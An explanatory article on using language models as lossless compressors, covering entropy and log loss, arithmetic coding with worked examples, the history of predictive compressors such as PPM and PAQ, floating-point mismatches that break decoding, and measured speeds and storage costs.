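# Language models as lossless compressors, and what good compression says about learned world models

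## Probabilities, code lengths and the loss language models are trained on

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Lossless compression means rewriting a file in fewer bits so that a second program can restore the original exactly, as zip does for documents. Any program that assigns probabilities to the next symbol of a file can drive a lossless compressor, and the better its predictions, the smaller the compressed file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used large language models this way in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They found that a model trained mostly on text compressed images and speech into fewer bits than the standard image and audio formats, not counting the size of the model itself.

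In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a prize for compressing a fixed extract of English Wikipedia, with the aim of advancing general intelligence. In the talk *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) is doubtful, saying that nobody knows whether the winning programs learn grammar, meaning or just Wikipedia's formatting. The dispute depends on a few quantities that have exact definitions.

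### From next-token probabilities to the probability of a text

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, such as whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. An autoregressive language model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token, with the probabilities adding up to 1. After "She put the kettle on the", a model might give "stove" a probability of 1/2, "table" 1/16 and "giraffe" almost 0.

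The chain rule of probability turns these separate predictions into one probability for a whole text:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, however far back the dependence between tokens reaches. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, it gives the text a probability of 1/64. For a text of a thousand tokens the product is extremely small, so in practice people add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. In this example, the base-2 logarithms of the inverse probabilities 2, 4 and 8 are 1, 2 and 3. These are also lengths in bits, and they add up to 6, the base-2 logarithm of 64.

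### Why a likely event deserves a short code

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives an example in which assigning shorter code words to more probable letters reduces the average number of bits. A source emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code with equal-length words uses two bits per letter. Shannon's code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, which averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. A receiver can decode the stream without separators because no code word is the beginning of another.

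That last condition is what makes short code words expensive. Once A is 0, no other word may start with 0, so half of all possible bit strings are gone. A code word of length ℓ uses up a share 2^−ℓ of the available strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. The best policy is to give each event a share equal to its probability p, which makes its length

ℓ = log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p

An ideal code gives 1 bit to an event with probability 1/2, 10 bits to one with probability 1/1024, and none to an event that is certain. When the probability is not a power of 1/2, the ideal length is not a whole number, and a code that treats each letter separately has to round it. Coding long stretches of text as a unit removes nearly all of this waste. Arithmetic coding treats a whole file as one unit and adds about two bits in total to the ideal length.

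Entropy is the average of these ideal lengths, weighted by how often each event occurs:

H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The entropy of the four-letter source is 1.75 bits, so the code above is already optimal. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely, which for four letters gives 2 bits. Because entropy is an average, individual messages can take fewer bits. Eight A's in a row take 8 bits, while eight letters from this source take 14 on average.

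Shannon's source coding theorem makes entropy the floor for lossless compression. If L is the average number of bits that a code uses per symbol, then

L ≥ H

and suitable codes bring L as close to H as one likes. Shannon proved the second half by constructing such a code. Take all possible messages of N symbols and sort them from most to least probable. For each message, add up the probabilities of all the messages ahead of it in the list, write the sum as a binary fraction, and keep just enough digits to tell it apart from every later sum. A message with probability p needs fewer than log₂(1/p) + 1 digits. The waste is therefore under one bit for the whole block, or 1/N of a bit per symbol, and it vanishes as the blocks grow.

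### Log loss and excess code length

All of this assumes that the true probabilities are known, and for language nobody knows them. A compressor has to work with a model's probabilities, q, while the text follows some other distribution, p. Each token then takes log₂(1/q) bits instead of log₂(1/p). The average of log₂(1/q) over text from the source is the log loss, or cross-entropy. A little algebra splits it in two:

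Σ p log₂(1/q) = Σ p log₂(1/p) + Σ p log₂(p/q)

The expected code length is the entropy (the first term on the right) plus the excess code length (the second). The excess code length, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities differ from the source's.

Suppose the four letters are equally likely, but the compressor keeps the code built for probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The average length is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits, which is 0.25 more than the entropy of 2 bits, so the compressed file is larger than if every letter had simply been given two bits. The lecture notes for Stanford's *EE274*, a course on data compression, give a similar example, in which the same code averages 1.53 bits on a very lopsided source and 2.1 on a flatter one.

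The excess is never negative, as McAllester (2017) proves in *Information Theory and Distribution Modeling*. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of log(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. Averaging q/p with weights p gives the sum of all the q's, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So the average of log(p/q) is at least 0, and it equals 0 only when q matches p.

Pretraining is the long first phase of building a language model, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to lower its log loss on a large body of text. The entropy of the source does not depend on the weights, so the optimiser can reduce only the part of the expected loss above that entropy. Each bit it removes from the loss also removes a bit from the expected size of the compressed text. Minimising pretraining loss is therefore the same problem as minimising compressed size, which is why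 Delétang and colleagues describe current training as using "a maximum-compression objective". The match is exact for the text being scored, because its ideal code length under the model is its total loss. For new text, the equality holds on average if the new text comes from the same source as the old.

Anyone can measure a model's log loss on a sample of text, but as McAllester points out, nobody can measure the true entropy of language, which "presumably involves semantic truth". The measured loss is only an upper bound on that entropy, so we cannot tell from it how much is irreducible uncertainty about what a writer will put next and how much is the model's own error. In 1948 Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and he was right about the coding step, since a coder needs only probabilities. Whether a predictor can get those probabilities right while ignoring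 what the text is about is a separate question.

### From nats per token to bits per byte

Machine-learning papers usually report loss with natural logarithms, in units called nats, and per token. Compression papers count bits per byte of original text. Going from one to the other takes three steps. For a loss of 2.0 nats per token:

1. Divide by ln 2, which is about 0.693, to get bits: 2.0 / 0.693 = 2.885 bits per token.
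2. Divide by the average number of bytes in a token. At 4 bytes per token, 2.885 / 4 = 0.72 bits per byte.
3. Divide by 8, the number of bits in an uncompressed byte: 0.72 / 8 = 0.09, a compression rate of about 9%.

At a loss of 2.0 nats per token, a one-megabyte file would shrink to roughly 90 kilobytes. The model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 7.4 equally likely tokens.

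The same loss per token can mean different compression rates, depending on the number of bytes per token. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) used a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with a small vocabulary of about 8,000 entries. They measured 3.92 bytes per token on general web text but only 2.82 on mathematical web pages. A loss of 2.0 nats would therefore mean a compression rate of 9.2% on the web text and 12.8% on the mathematics. Two models with different tokenizers can also have different losses per token yet compress a file equally well, so bits per byte is the fairer measure. On excerpts from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, Badger and Neligeorge cite 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters. At 4 bytes per token, that would be a loss of about 1.5 nats.

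### Prediction and compression before language models

The idea that a good predictor makes a good compressor is decades older than large language models. Shannon estimated how predictable English is in 1948, and in 1951 his *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* used a person as the language model. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, with the space counted as a 27th letter, and learned the right answer after each miss. In one passage the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly (69%), with most errors at the beginnings of words and syllables.

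Shannon then replaced every correct guess with a dash and kept only the missed letters. This "reduced text" loses no information, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make exactly the same guesses, could read each dash as a correct guess and restore the passage in full. A predictive compressor works the same way, with the sender and receiver running the same predictor and only its mistakes passing between them.

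To estimate entropy, Shannon had the subject keep guessing each letter until it was right and recorded the number of tries. Given the 100 preceding letters, the subject got 80 out of 100 letters on the first try and 7 on the second. Since the text can be recovered from the numbers of tries, its entropy cannot exceed theirs, which gave an upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter. The lower bound, 0.6 bits, is the entropy of the least uncertain language that could have produced the same pattern of tries. Letter frequencies alone give 4.03 bits. Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error, and the proof of the lower bound assumes ideal guessing, which people don't achieve. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that Cover and King used a gambling method in 1978 to lower the upper bound to 1.25 bits on the same text.

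Llama's 0.54 bits does not show that the model has beaten Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, because the two figures describe different texts in different alphabets, and Shannon's subject saw at most 100 letters of context. Shannon expected the entropy to fall further once structure across paragraphs and chapters was included.

By the 1980s, software could play the guessing game. In 1984 Cleary and Witten introduced prediction by partial matching (PPM). Their paper, *Data Compression Using Adaptive Coding and Partial String Matching*, reports coding English in as little as 2.2 bits per character with no prior knowledge of the text. PPM looks up the last few characters, counts what followed them earlier in the same file, and turns the counts into probabilities. If it has never seen a character follow that context, it falls back to a shorter one. Speed and memory use were early concerns, but Moffat's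 *Implementing the PPM Data Compression Scheme* describes a variant that ran at over 4 kilobytes a second on a small workstation, using about 0.2 more bits per character.

PPM can only use an unbroken run of preceding characters. *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression* (Mahoney, 2005) describes PAQ, a family of open-source programs begun in January 2002 that dropped this restriction. PAQ predicts one bit at a time. Many small models each use a different feature of the past, such as the previous whole word or the byte directly above in a table, to compute the evidence for a 0 and for a 1. A mixer then takes a weighted sum of the evidence. From 2003 on, the program also adjusted the weights after every bit, in the direction that would have shortened the code for that bit. This is gradient descent on log loss, as in pretraining but on a tiny scale. On the Calgary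 corpus, a standard set of 14 files, gzip compressed the data to 32% of its original size in 2 seconds. A 2004 descendant of PAQ compressed it to 19%, but needed an estimated 35 minutes.

Neural networks were used for compression before PAQ. Schmidhuber and Heil (1994), in *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, trained a network to give probabilities for the next character and fed them to a standard coder. It compressed short German newspaper articles better than the Lempel–Ziv methods behind gzip, which replace repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. According to Mahoney (2000), in *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*, it was about 1,000 times slower than standard methods, and training took days for a file of 10 to 20 kilobytes. Mahoney's network had two layers and learned in a single pass while compressing. It compressed *Alice in Wonderland* to 2.13 bits per character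 in 26 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer, compared with 2.85 for gzip and 2.06 for the best PPM program. By 2019 the programmer Fabrice Bellard was using transformers, the network design behind today's language models, to make the predictions. Badger and Neligeorge report 0.85 bits per byte for compressors of that kind on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.58 for gzip.

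## How arithmetic coding turns a language model into a compressor

Shannon's 1948 code comes within one bit of the ideal length for a whole message, but it requires a list of every possible message, sorted by probability. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion messages of just three tokens, so nobody can build this list for a text of ordinary length. Arithmetic coding, which Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen each published in 1976, also turns a message into a binary fraction, but it doesn't need the list. It encodes the text one token at a time, using only the model's probabilities for the next token at each step.

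### Encoding a message

The encoder keeps track of an interval of numbers. It starts with [0, 1), meaning all the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. For each token of the text it does three things:

1. It runs the model on the tokens so far to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It cuts the current interval into one piece per token, in a fixed order, and makes each piece as wide as the token's probability requires. A token with probability 1/4 gets a quarter of the interval.
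3. It keeps the piece belonging to the token that actually comes next and discards the others.

Suppose the current interval runs from low to high. Write q(x) for the probability of the actual next token x, and F(x) for the total probability of the tokens ahead of x in the fixed order. The new interval is then

new low = low + (high − low) × F(x)

new high = low + (high − low) × (F(x) + q(x))

Each step multiplies the width of the interval by q(x). By the chain rule, the width after the last token equals the probability the model assigns to the whole text, so more likely texts end in wider intervals.

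The encoder then has to identify its final interval with a string of bits. Each string stands for an interval found by starting from [0, 1) and halving once per bit, where 0 keeps the lower half and 1 keeps the upper half. The string 01 therefore stands for [0.25, 0.5). The encoder outputs the shortest string whose interval lies entirely inside its final interval.

Take a toy language with four tokens and the message "very cold weather". The model gives these probabilities:

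| Tokens so far | very | cold | wet | weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| very | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| very cold | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The three tokens of the message have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, so its ideal code length is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. The encoder proceeds as follows:

- "very" is first in the order and has probability 1/2, so it gets the lower half of [0, 1). The interval becomes [0, 0.5).
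- "cold" has a probability of 1/4 and a total of 1/4 ahead of it, so it gets the second quarter of [0, 0.5). The interval becomes [0.125, 0.25).
- "weather" has a probability of 1/2 and a total of 1/2 ahead of it, so it gets the upper half of [0.125, 0.25). The interval becomes [0.1875, 0.25).

The final interval has width 0.0625, or 1/16. The bits 0, 0, 1 and 1 narrow [0, 1) to [0, 0.5), [0, 0.25), [0.125, 0.25) and then [0.1875, 0.25), which is exactly that interval. The compressed message is 0011, and its 4 bits match the ideal length.

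### Decoding it again

The decoder has a copy of the model and the bits 0011, which equal 0.1875 when read as a binary fraction. It runs the model with no context and cuts [0, 1) exactly as the encoder did. The number 0.1875 falls in [0, 0.5), the piece for "very", so that is the first token.

Next the decoder runs the model on "very" and divides [0, 0.5) into pieces. The piece for "very" is [0, 0.125) and the piece for "cold" is [0.125, 0.25). Since 0.1875 falls in the piece for "cold", the second token is "cold". With "very cold" as the context, the piece for "wet" ends at 0.1875 and the piece for "weather" starts there, so the third token is "weather".

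The decoder could keep dividing the interval and producing tokens forever, so a compressor either stores the number of tokens in the file or adds an end-of-text token to the vocabulary.

The bits in the compressed file only pick out pieces of an interval, and the decoder has to run the model to find out where the pieces lie and which tokens they represent. The file contains neither the tokens nor their probabilities.

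### Two bits of waste per message

The toy example works out exactly because all its probabilities are powers of 1/2, so the pieces line up with the halvings. Delétang and colleagues give a less tidy example, encoding the string AIXI with an alphabet of A, I and X. The model gives the first A a probability of 0.45, so the interval becomes [0, 0.45). The next letter, I, has a probability of 0.6 and takes the part of that interval from 20% to 80%, which is [0.09, 0.36). After all four letters the interval is [0.322, 0.341), which has a width of 0.019, so the ideal length is log₂(1/0.019), or about 5.7 bits.

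No bit string has exactly this interval:

- 01010 stands for [0.3125, 0.34375), which sticks out at both ends.
- 010101 stands for [0.328125, 0.34375), which still sticks out at the top.
- 0101010 stands for [0.328125, 0.3359375), which fits.

The output is therefore 7 bits, about 1.3 more than the ideal. The 6-bit fraction 0.010101 is also inside the final interval, but if other data followed it in the file, the decoder could read a number as high as 0.34375 and get the last letter wrong. The 7 bits prevent this error because every number that starts with them lies inside the final interval.

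The waste can never reach two bits. Let p be the width of the final interval, and let k be log₂(1/p) rounded up to a whole number, plus 1. Strings of k bits divide [0, 1) into slots of width 2^−k, which is at most p/2. Starting from the bottom of the final interval, the next slot boundary is less than one slot away, and the slot that begins there ends less than two slots away, so it fits inside. The code is then k bits long, and

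k < log₂(1/p) + 2

For AIXI, 5.7 rounds up to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. (The formula printed in the paper rounds the other way and gives 6, one bit too few for its own example.)

This waste occurs once per message, whatever its length. A text of 1,000 tokens at 3 bits per token takes 3,000 bits, and rounding adds less than 0.1%.

Huffman coding, the standard alternative since 1952, gives each symbol its own code word, so every symbol takes a whole number of bits. It builds the best such code by repeatedly joining the two least likely symbols into one. Each code word needs at least one bit, even for a symbol that is almost certain. If a source emits one symbol with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits per symbol. Arithmetic coding stores 1,000 of these symbols in about 83 bits, while Huffman coding takes 1,000. In general, Huffman coding exceeds the entropy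 by less than one bit per symbol on average, but the excess can come close to one bit.

Coding symbols in blocks would reduce the waste from whole-bit code words, but the number of possible blocks grows exponentially with their length. A language model's probabilities also change after every token, so the compressor would need a new Huffman code for the whole vocabulary each time. Whole-bit code words waste the most when the model is nearly certain of the next token, which it often is.

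### Releasing bits early and working with limited precision

A program that followed the description literally would soon run out of numerical precision. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token text ends in an interval about 2^−3000 wide, far too narrow for an ordinary 64-bit number to represent. Practical coders avoid this by sending each bit as soon as it is determined.

If the whole interval lies in the lower half of [0, 1), the first output bit must be 0, whatever tokens follow. The coder writes the 0 and stretches the lower half to fill [0, 1). If the interval lies in the upper half, it writes a 1 and stretches that half. In the toy example, "very" gives [0, 0.5), so the coder writes 0 and is back at [0, 1). Then "cold" gives [0.25, 0.5), so it writes 0, stretches to [0.5, 1), writes 1 and is back at [0, 1). "Weather" gives [0.5, 1), so it writes 1. The output is the same 0011, but the coder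 has written the bits for the first two tokens before it encodes the third.

An interval can also shrink around the midpoint, as [0.4, 0.6) does, so that neither half contains it. The coder then stretches the middle half, from 0.25 to 0.75, to fill [0, 1) and counts one pending bit. This turns [0.4, 0.6) into [0.3, 0.7), which is still within the middle half, so the coder stretches again and gets [0.1, 0.9), with two pending bits. Once a later token settles the first bit, the coder writes it, followed by the pending bits with the opposite value, so the output is 011 or 100. With these two rules, the interval never becomes too small for the coder's arithmetic. According to Delétang and colleagues, a coder that works with B-bit numbers adds on the order of n × 2^−B bits over n symbols, which is negligible at 32 or 64 bits.

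Coders usually work with whole numbers, so they also round the model's probabilities to counts out of a fixed total. Every token must get at least one count, because the encoder cannot store a text containing a token whose piece of the interval has zero width. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) shows how much this minimum can hurt compression in a compressor that uses a small language model with 49,152 tokens. With a total of 2^16 = 65,536 counts, the minimums take up 75% of the range, leaving a quarter for the actual probabilities. A token with a model probability near 1 then gets about a quarter of the interval and takes 2 bits to store instead of almost none. Raising the total to 2^24, about 16.8 million, cuts the loss to about 0.004 bits per token.

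Delétang and colleagues had a related difficulty with their large models, which gave them only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. They rescaled those 100 probabilities to add up to 1. This left no piece of the interval for any other token, so a complete compressor would need an escape code for those tokens, much as PPM needs one for a character it has never seen in a given context.

### The decoder needs exactly the same probabilities

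If the model predicts poorly, the intervals shrink faster and the file gets longer, but the decoder still recovers every token. However, the encoder and decoder must use exactly the same model. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues point out in *Waiting to Decompress* that the decoder needs the same weights, tokenizer and preprocessing, and that even a change in the floating-point arithmetic can make the file unreadable.

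Suppose that, in the toy message, the decoder's copy of the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.25001 after "very cold", instead of 0.25, and lowers the probability of "weather" by the same amount. The boundary between the two pieces moves up from 0.1875 to 0.18750125. The number in the file is still 0.1875, which now falls in the piece for "wet", so the decoder outputs "very cold wet" instead of "very cold weather". In a longer text, it would then predict the next token from the wrong context, get quite different probabilities and make more errors.

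That example is contrived because the number sits exactly on a boundary. In a long file, a mismatch can break decoding without such a coincidence, because errors grow. Each time the coder writes a bit, it doubles the interval and any disagreement about where the interval begins. A disagreement of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the whole interval after about ten bits, or three or four typical tokens.

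Computers routinely produce such disagreements because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* using 16-bit numbers, the format in which many models run. This format cannot represent 2049 and rounds it to 2048, so (2048 + 1) − 2048 gives 0, while 2048 + (1 − 2048) gives 1. Every layer of a language model computes long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split up for speed in ways that depend on how many texts and tokens they are handling at once. The same model can therefore give slightly different probabilities for the same text on the same chip.

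The differences are larger between chips. In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) used Llama 3.1 to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short pieces of Jane Austen's *Emma* on one Apple laptop, then tried to decompress them on another with a newer chip. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decompressed correctly. Most began with one or two correct tokens, followed by unrelated text. A short article on the 2009 Russian film *Crush* decompressed into advertising for rock crushers and cement mills.

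#### Agreeing on rounded probabilities

Adler and Tang's remedy, PMATIC, lets the encoder and decoder compute slightly different model probabilities and still use the same ones for coding. It gives every token a fixed string of bits (17 bits for Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens) and codes the bits one at a time. For each bit, both sides compute the probability that it is 1 from the summed probabilities of the tokens that match the bits coded so far.

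PMATIC divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, and the encoder and decoder each replace their exact probability with the centre of its bin. A small disagreement between their probabilities then makes no difference unless they fall in different bins, which can happen near an edge. The method assumes a maximum disagreement, δ, so the encoder can detect this risk. Before each token bit, it sends a helper bit, which is 0 if the decoder should use the centre of its bin and 1 if it should use the nearest edge. With four bins and δ = 0.01, a probability of 0.482 becomes 0.375 and the helper bit is 0. A probability of 0.507 is within 0.01 of the edge at 0.5, so it becomes 0.5 and the helper bit is 1. The helper bits use a fixed probability that does not come from the model, so the decoder always reads them correctly.

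Adler and Tang prove that if the two sides never differ by more than δ, decoding is always correct. On the two laptops, decoding still failed on every file with δ = 0.001 and worked on every file with δ = 0.01. But tolerating a mismatch makes the compressed file larger, because the helper bits take up space and the rounded probabilities are less accurate. On a sample of Wikipedia text, ordinary arithmetic coding with Llama 3.1 gave a compression rate of 7.8%. PMATIC gave 8.5% with δ at 0.00001 and 24.9% with δ at 0.01, so making the file readable on the second laptop more than tripled its size.

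Some of that is avoidable. At the highest tolerance, helper bits filled about a third of the compressed files, averaged over all models and texts. The coder used an 8% probability that a helper bit would be 1, but only about 1% were, so a better estimate would make them take up less space.

#### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The other approach prevents the disagreement. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a design for batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two matrices, and a batch-invariant kernel does the additions for each text in the same order no matter what else the GPU is processing. Yan and colleagues rewrote the main operations of a language model in this way. Their kernels pad the data to blocks of a fixed size and add up each block in a fixed order, in 32-bit precision even where the model's own numbers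 have 16 bits. The encoder also has to discard old context at the same points as the decoder. With these changes, the compressor restored 20 test files and a combined 10-megabyte file byte for byte.

The guarantee holds only if both sides use the same kernels and the same type of GPU, so it would not have helped with the two laptops. Even with the new kernels, when Yan and colleagues had two models take turns at decoding, some files were still decoded incorrectly in 16-bit arithmetic. They could not find the first operation that differed, so they ran that experiment in 32-bit arithmetic instead. Kipf and colleagues take the simpler precaution of always processing the same number of texts at once. That makes a single program repeatable, but the encoder still can't process the text in larger steps than the decoder, which would be much faster.

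### Why decoding is slow

The encoder has the whole text from the start, and a transformer can process many positions of a known text in one call, so the encoder can get the probabilities for a long stretch of tokens at once. The decoder, however, needs token 500 to get the probabilities for token 501, and it can recover token 500 only after running the model on the first 499. Decoding therefore takes one model call per token, in sequence.

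Practical compressors reduce the number of model calls by splitting the file into streams and decoding them in parallel. In an example from Kipf and colleagues, decoding a text of 100,000 tokens takes 99,999 calls with one stream but only 9,999 with ten streams of 10,000 tokens, because each call produces ten tokens. However, each stream starts with no context, so its first tokens are harder to predict, and the file has to store the first token of each stream uncompressed.

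A compressor can also skip the language model where a predictor that needs less compute is good enough. Tacconelli's program counts the short token sequences in the file so far. When these counts leave less than 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the next token, it uses them and does not run the model. The decoder has the same counts, because they depend only on text it has already recovered, so it skips the model at the same places. On highly compressible text, the program skips the model for 30 to 70% of tokens, which also makes the files smaller.

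Another option is to get several tokens out of each call. Yan and colleagues trained additional output layers that predict the second, third and later tokens ahead from the same point in the text, so that one call covers up to six tokens. This costs bits, because the model has to predict the later tokens before the decoder has recovered the earlier ones. Someone who reads "Humpty" can be almost certain that the next word is "Dumpty", but it is much harder to guess "Dumpty" from the words before "Humpty". Even with perfect predictions, coding n tokens from one point after token t costs at least this many extra bits on average:

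Σ I(xₜ₊ₖ ; xₜ₊₁ … xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | x₁ … xₜ), summed over k = 2 to n

Here I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing the earlier tokens of the group saves on the later one. Separate predictions for each position cannot recover this loss, no matter how well the layers are trained.

### Measured speeds, and what rank codes lose

Yan and colleagues measured these trade-offs on one Nvidia H100 GPU with a small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and 256 streams. The table gives their averages for one-megabyte files of Wikipedia text, alongside results for xz, a strong conventional compressor. The sizes exclude the model's weights.

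| Method | Encoding speed | Decoding speed | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz, highest setting | 3.2 MB/s | 106.7 MB/s | 2.41 |
| Earlier language-model program | 14.1 KB/s | 14.3 KB/s | 0.89 |
| Same model, faster program | 81.1 KB/s | 43.2 KB/s | 0.88 |
| Same program, rank code | 100.7 KB/s | 47.6 KB/s | 1.31 |
| Same program, six tokens per call | 86.9 KB/s | 82.7 KB/s | 1.78 |

At 43.2 kilobytes a second, a one-gigabyte file takes more than six hours to decompress, compared with about nine seconds using xz. Larger models are slower. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, running in 32-bit precision with a single stream, decoded 0.28 kilobytes a second, or about a megabyte an hour.

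The faster program decodes about three times as fast as the earlier one and encodes nearly six times as fast, with the same model and practically the same file sizes. The earlier program spent 68% of its decoding time copying probabilities from the GPU to the CPU, about 151,000 for every token of every stream, and adding them up there to find the right piece of the interval. The faster program does the adding and searching on the GPU and sends back only the two ends of the chosen piece. Coding then takes less than 3% of the decoding time, and running the model takes about 80%.

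Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, found the same bottleneck on the encoding side. In their starting version, the arithmetic coder took 97% of the time. An encoder already has the true next token, so it needs only that token's piece of the interval, not every token's. Computing just this piece made the program almost 19 times as fast, from 1.8 to about 35 kilobytes a second. Their best result was 181 kilobytes a second on an Nvidia A100. They also tried PMATIC, but it was so slow that the test timed out.

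Rank codes replace arithmetic coding with a simpler record, the position of each true token in the model's list of guesses, ordered from most to least likely. The decoder looks up the same position in the same list. Shannon used this method in 1951, when he recorded how many tries a person needed to guess each letter. UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes a compressor that uses rank codes. Tiny errors in the probabilities do no harm as long as the order stays the same. Over millions of tokens, however, some pairs of guesses will be so close that an error swaps them, and the lab's compressor also relies on batch-invariant kernels.

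A rank doesn't record the probability the model assigned. In Yan and colleagues' rank code, the model's first guess takes 2 bits, the next three guesses take 4 bits each, guesses 5 to 32 take 7, and anything else takes 20. A first guess with a probability of 0.99 therefore takes 2 bits, although its ideal length is 0.014 bits. On Wikipedia text, the rank code decoded only 10% faster than arithmetic coding and used about 50% more bits. Adams and colleagues got a compression rate of 14% with arithmetic coding and about 16% with a Huffman code for the ranks. When they stored every rank in the same number of bits, the rate was 35%, worse than the 33% from zstd, a fast conventional compressor.

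Predicting six tokens per call roughly doubles the decoding speed, but it also doubles the size of the compressed Wikipedia text. On program code, the compressed files are larger than xz's at four or more tokens per call, although the model predicts code very well one token at a time. The next few characters of a program are often obvious, but the name of a variable three tokens later is not. Predicting several tokens at once is more useful when there is only one stream to decode, such as a single small block from an archive. Running the model on six tokens then takes hardly longer than on one, and decoding is 5.7 times as fast, though still only 1.5 kilobytes a second.

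### When the computing pays for itself

Because the compressed files are much smaller, they cost less to store, and the yearly savings eventually cover the cost of the computing. Kipf and colleagues calculated how long this would take for one tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) of Wikipedia text, using Amazon's prices of about $240 a year for storage and $0.80 an hour for a GPU. Compression with a language model pays for itself after 10 years compared with storing the text uncompressed, but only after 120 years compared with using a conventional compressor, which costs almost nothing to run and already removes most of the bulk. The calculation leaves out decompression, which requires running the model again.

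Speed depends a good deal on the settings. Kipf and colleagues' model handled 57.5 kibibytes (units of 1,024 bytes) a second when it kept its intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, and only 2.6 when it recomputed them at every step. Letting it look back over 1,024 tokens instead of 128 improved the compression rate from 12.9% to 12.5%, but cut the speed by more than half.

The break-even time is roughly proportional to the cost of computing, so later speed-ups shorten it. If Yan and colleagues' nearly sixfold gain in encoding speed carried over fully to the cheaper GPU in this calculation, the break-even time would fall from 10 years to a little under 2, or from 120 years to about 21. Kipf and colleagues expect language-model compression to become worthwhile within the next decade, because the price of GPU computing has been falling much faster than that of archival storage. Until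 then, the best candidates are archives that people write once and hardly ever read.

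## Whether a good compressor is also a good predictor

*Language Modeling Is Compression*, by Delétang and colleagues, claims that predictors can serve as compressors and compressors as predictors. The first holds because arithmetic coding can turn any next-token predictor into a compressor whose files are at most two bits longer than the model's total loss in bits. The second requires getting predictions from a compressor such as gzip, which outputs a file but no probabilities.

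### Reading probabilities from code lengths

An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an event with probability p. Conversely, a code that uses c(x) bits to store a message x implies a probability of 2^−c(x) for x. If these values sum to a total Z below 1, dividing each by Z gives proper probabilities.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, work out how good these probabilities are. The log loss on message x is c(x) + log₂ Z, so averaging over the source and subtracting the entropy gives

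excess code length = (average of c(x) − H) + log₂ Z

Z is at most 1 for any code in which no code word is the beginning of another, so the last term is never positive. A compressor that comes within 5 bits of the entropy therefore defines probabilities with an excess of at most 5 bits. For whole messages, good compression is equivalent to good probabilities, however the compressor works.

A language model has to give probabilities for the next token, however. The usual method is to compress the text so far, x, and then compress it again with a candidate y added at the end. The extra length is taken as the code length of y:

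P(y | x) is proportional to 2^−(c(xy) − c(x))

Suppose a compressor needs 120 bits for "She put the kettle on the", 122 with "stove" added and 135 with "giraffe" added. Halving a word's weight for each extra bit gives 1/4 for "stove" and 1/32,768 for "giraffe", before rescaling the weights to sum to 1. *Prediction by Compression* (2010) describes a simpler version that always picks the symbol with the shortest compressed result. Both versions work with any compressor, but they are slow because the program has to compress the whole text again at every position. The work generally grows with the square of the text's length, as *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* (2025) notes.

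The method also has a logical gap. The probability that a text begins with x is the sum of the probabilities of all complete texts that begin with x. The probability implied by the code length of x, compressed as a complete text, need not match that sum. A compressor could therefore work very well on complete articles but poorly on articles that break off mid-sentence. Goldberg and colleagues warn that a good overall compression rate does not in general guarantee accurate next-token probabilities.

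### Generating text, images and sound with gzip

Delétang and colleagues generated data with gzip and compared the results with samples from Chinchilla, a family of Google DeepMind language models with up to 70 billion parameters. For text, they supplied a 1,948-byte excerpt from a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords, ending with "he or", and generated 100 more bytes. One of gzip's continuations began "Suasa8g thformp0iufoof Lo". The largest Chinchilla model continued with "she may use either title" and a remark about hereditary peerages.

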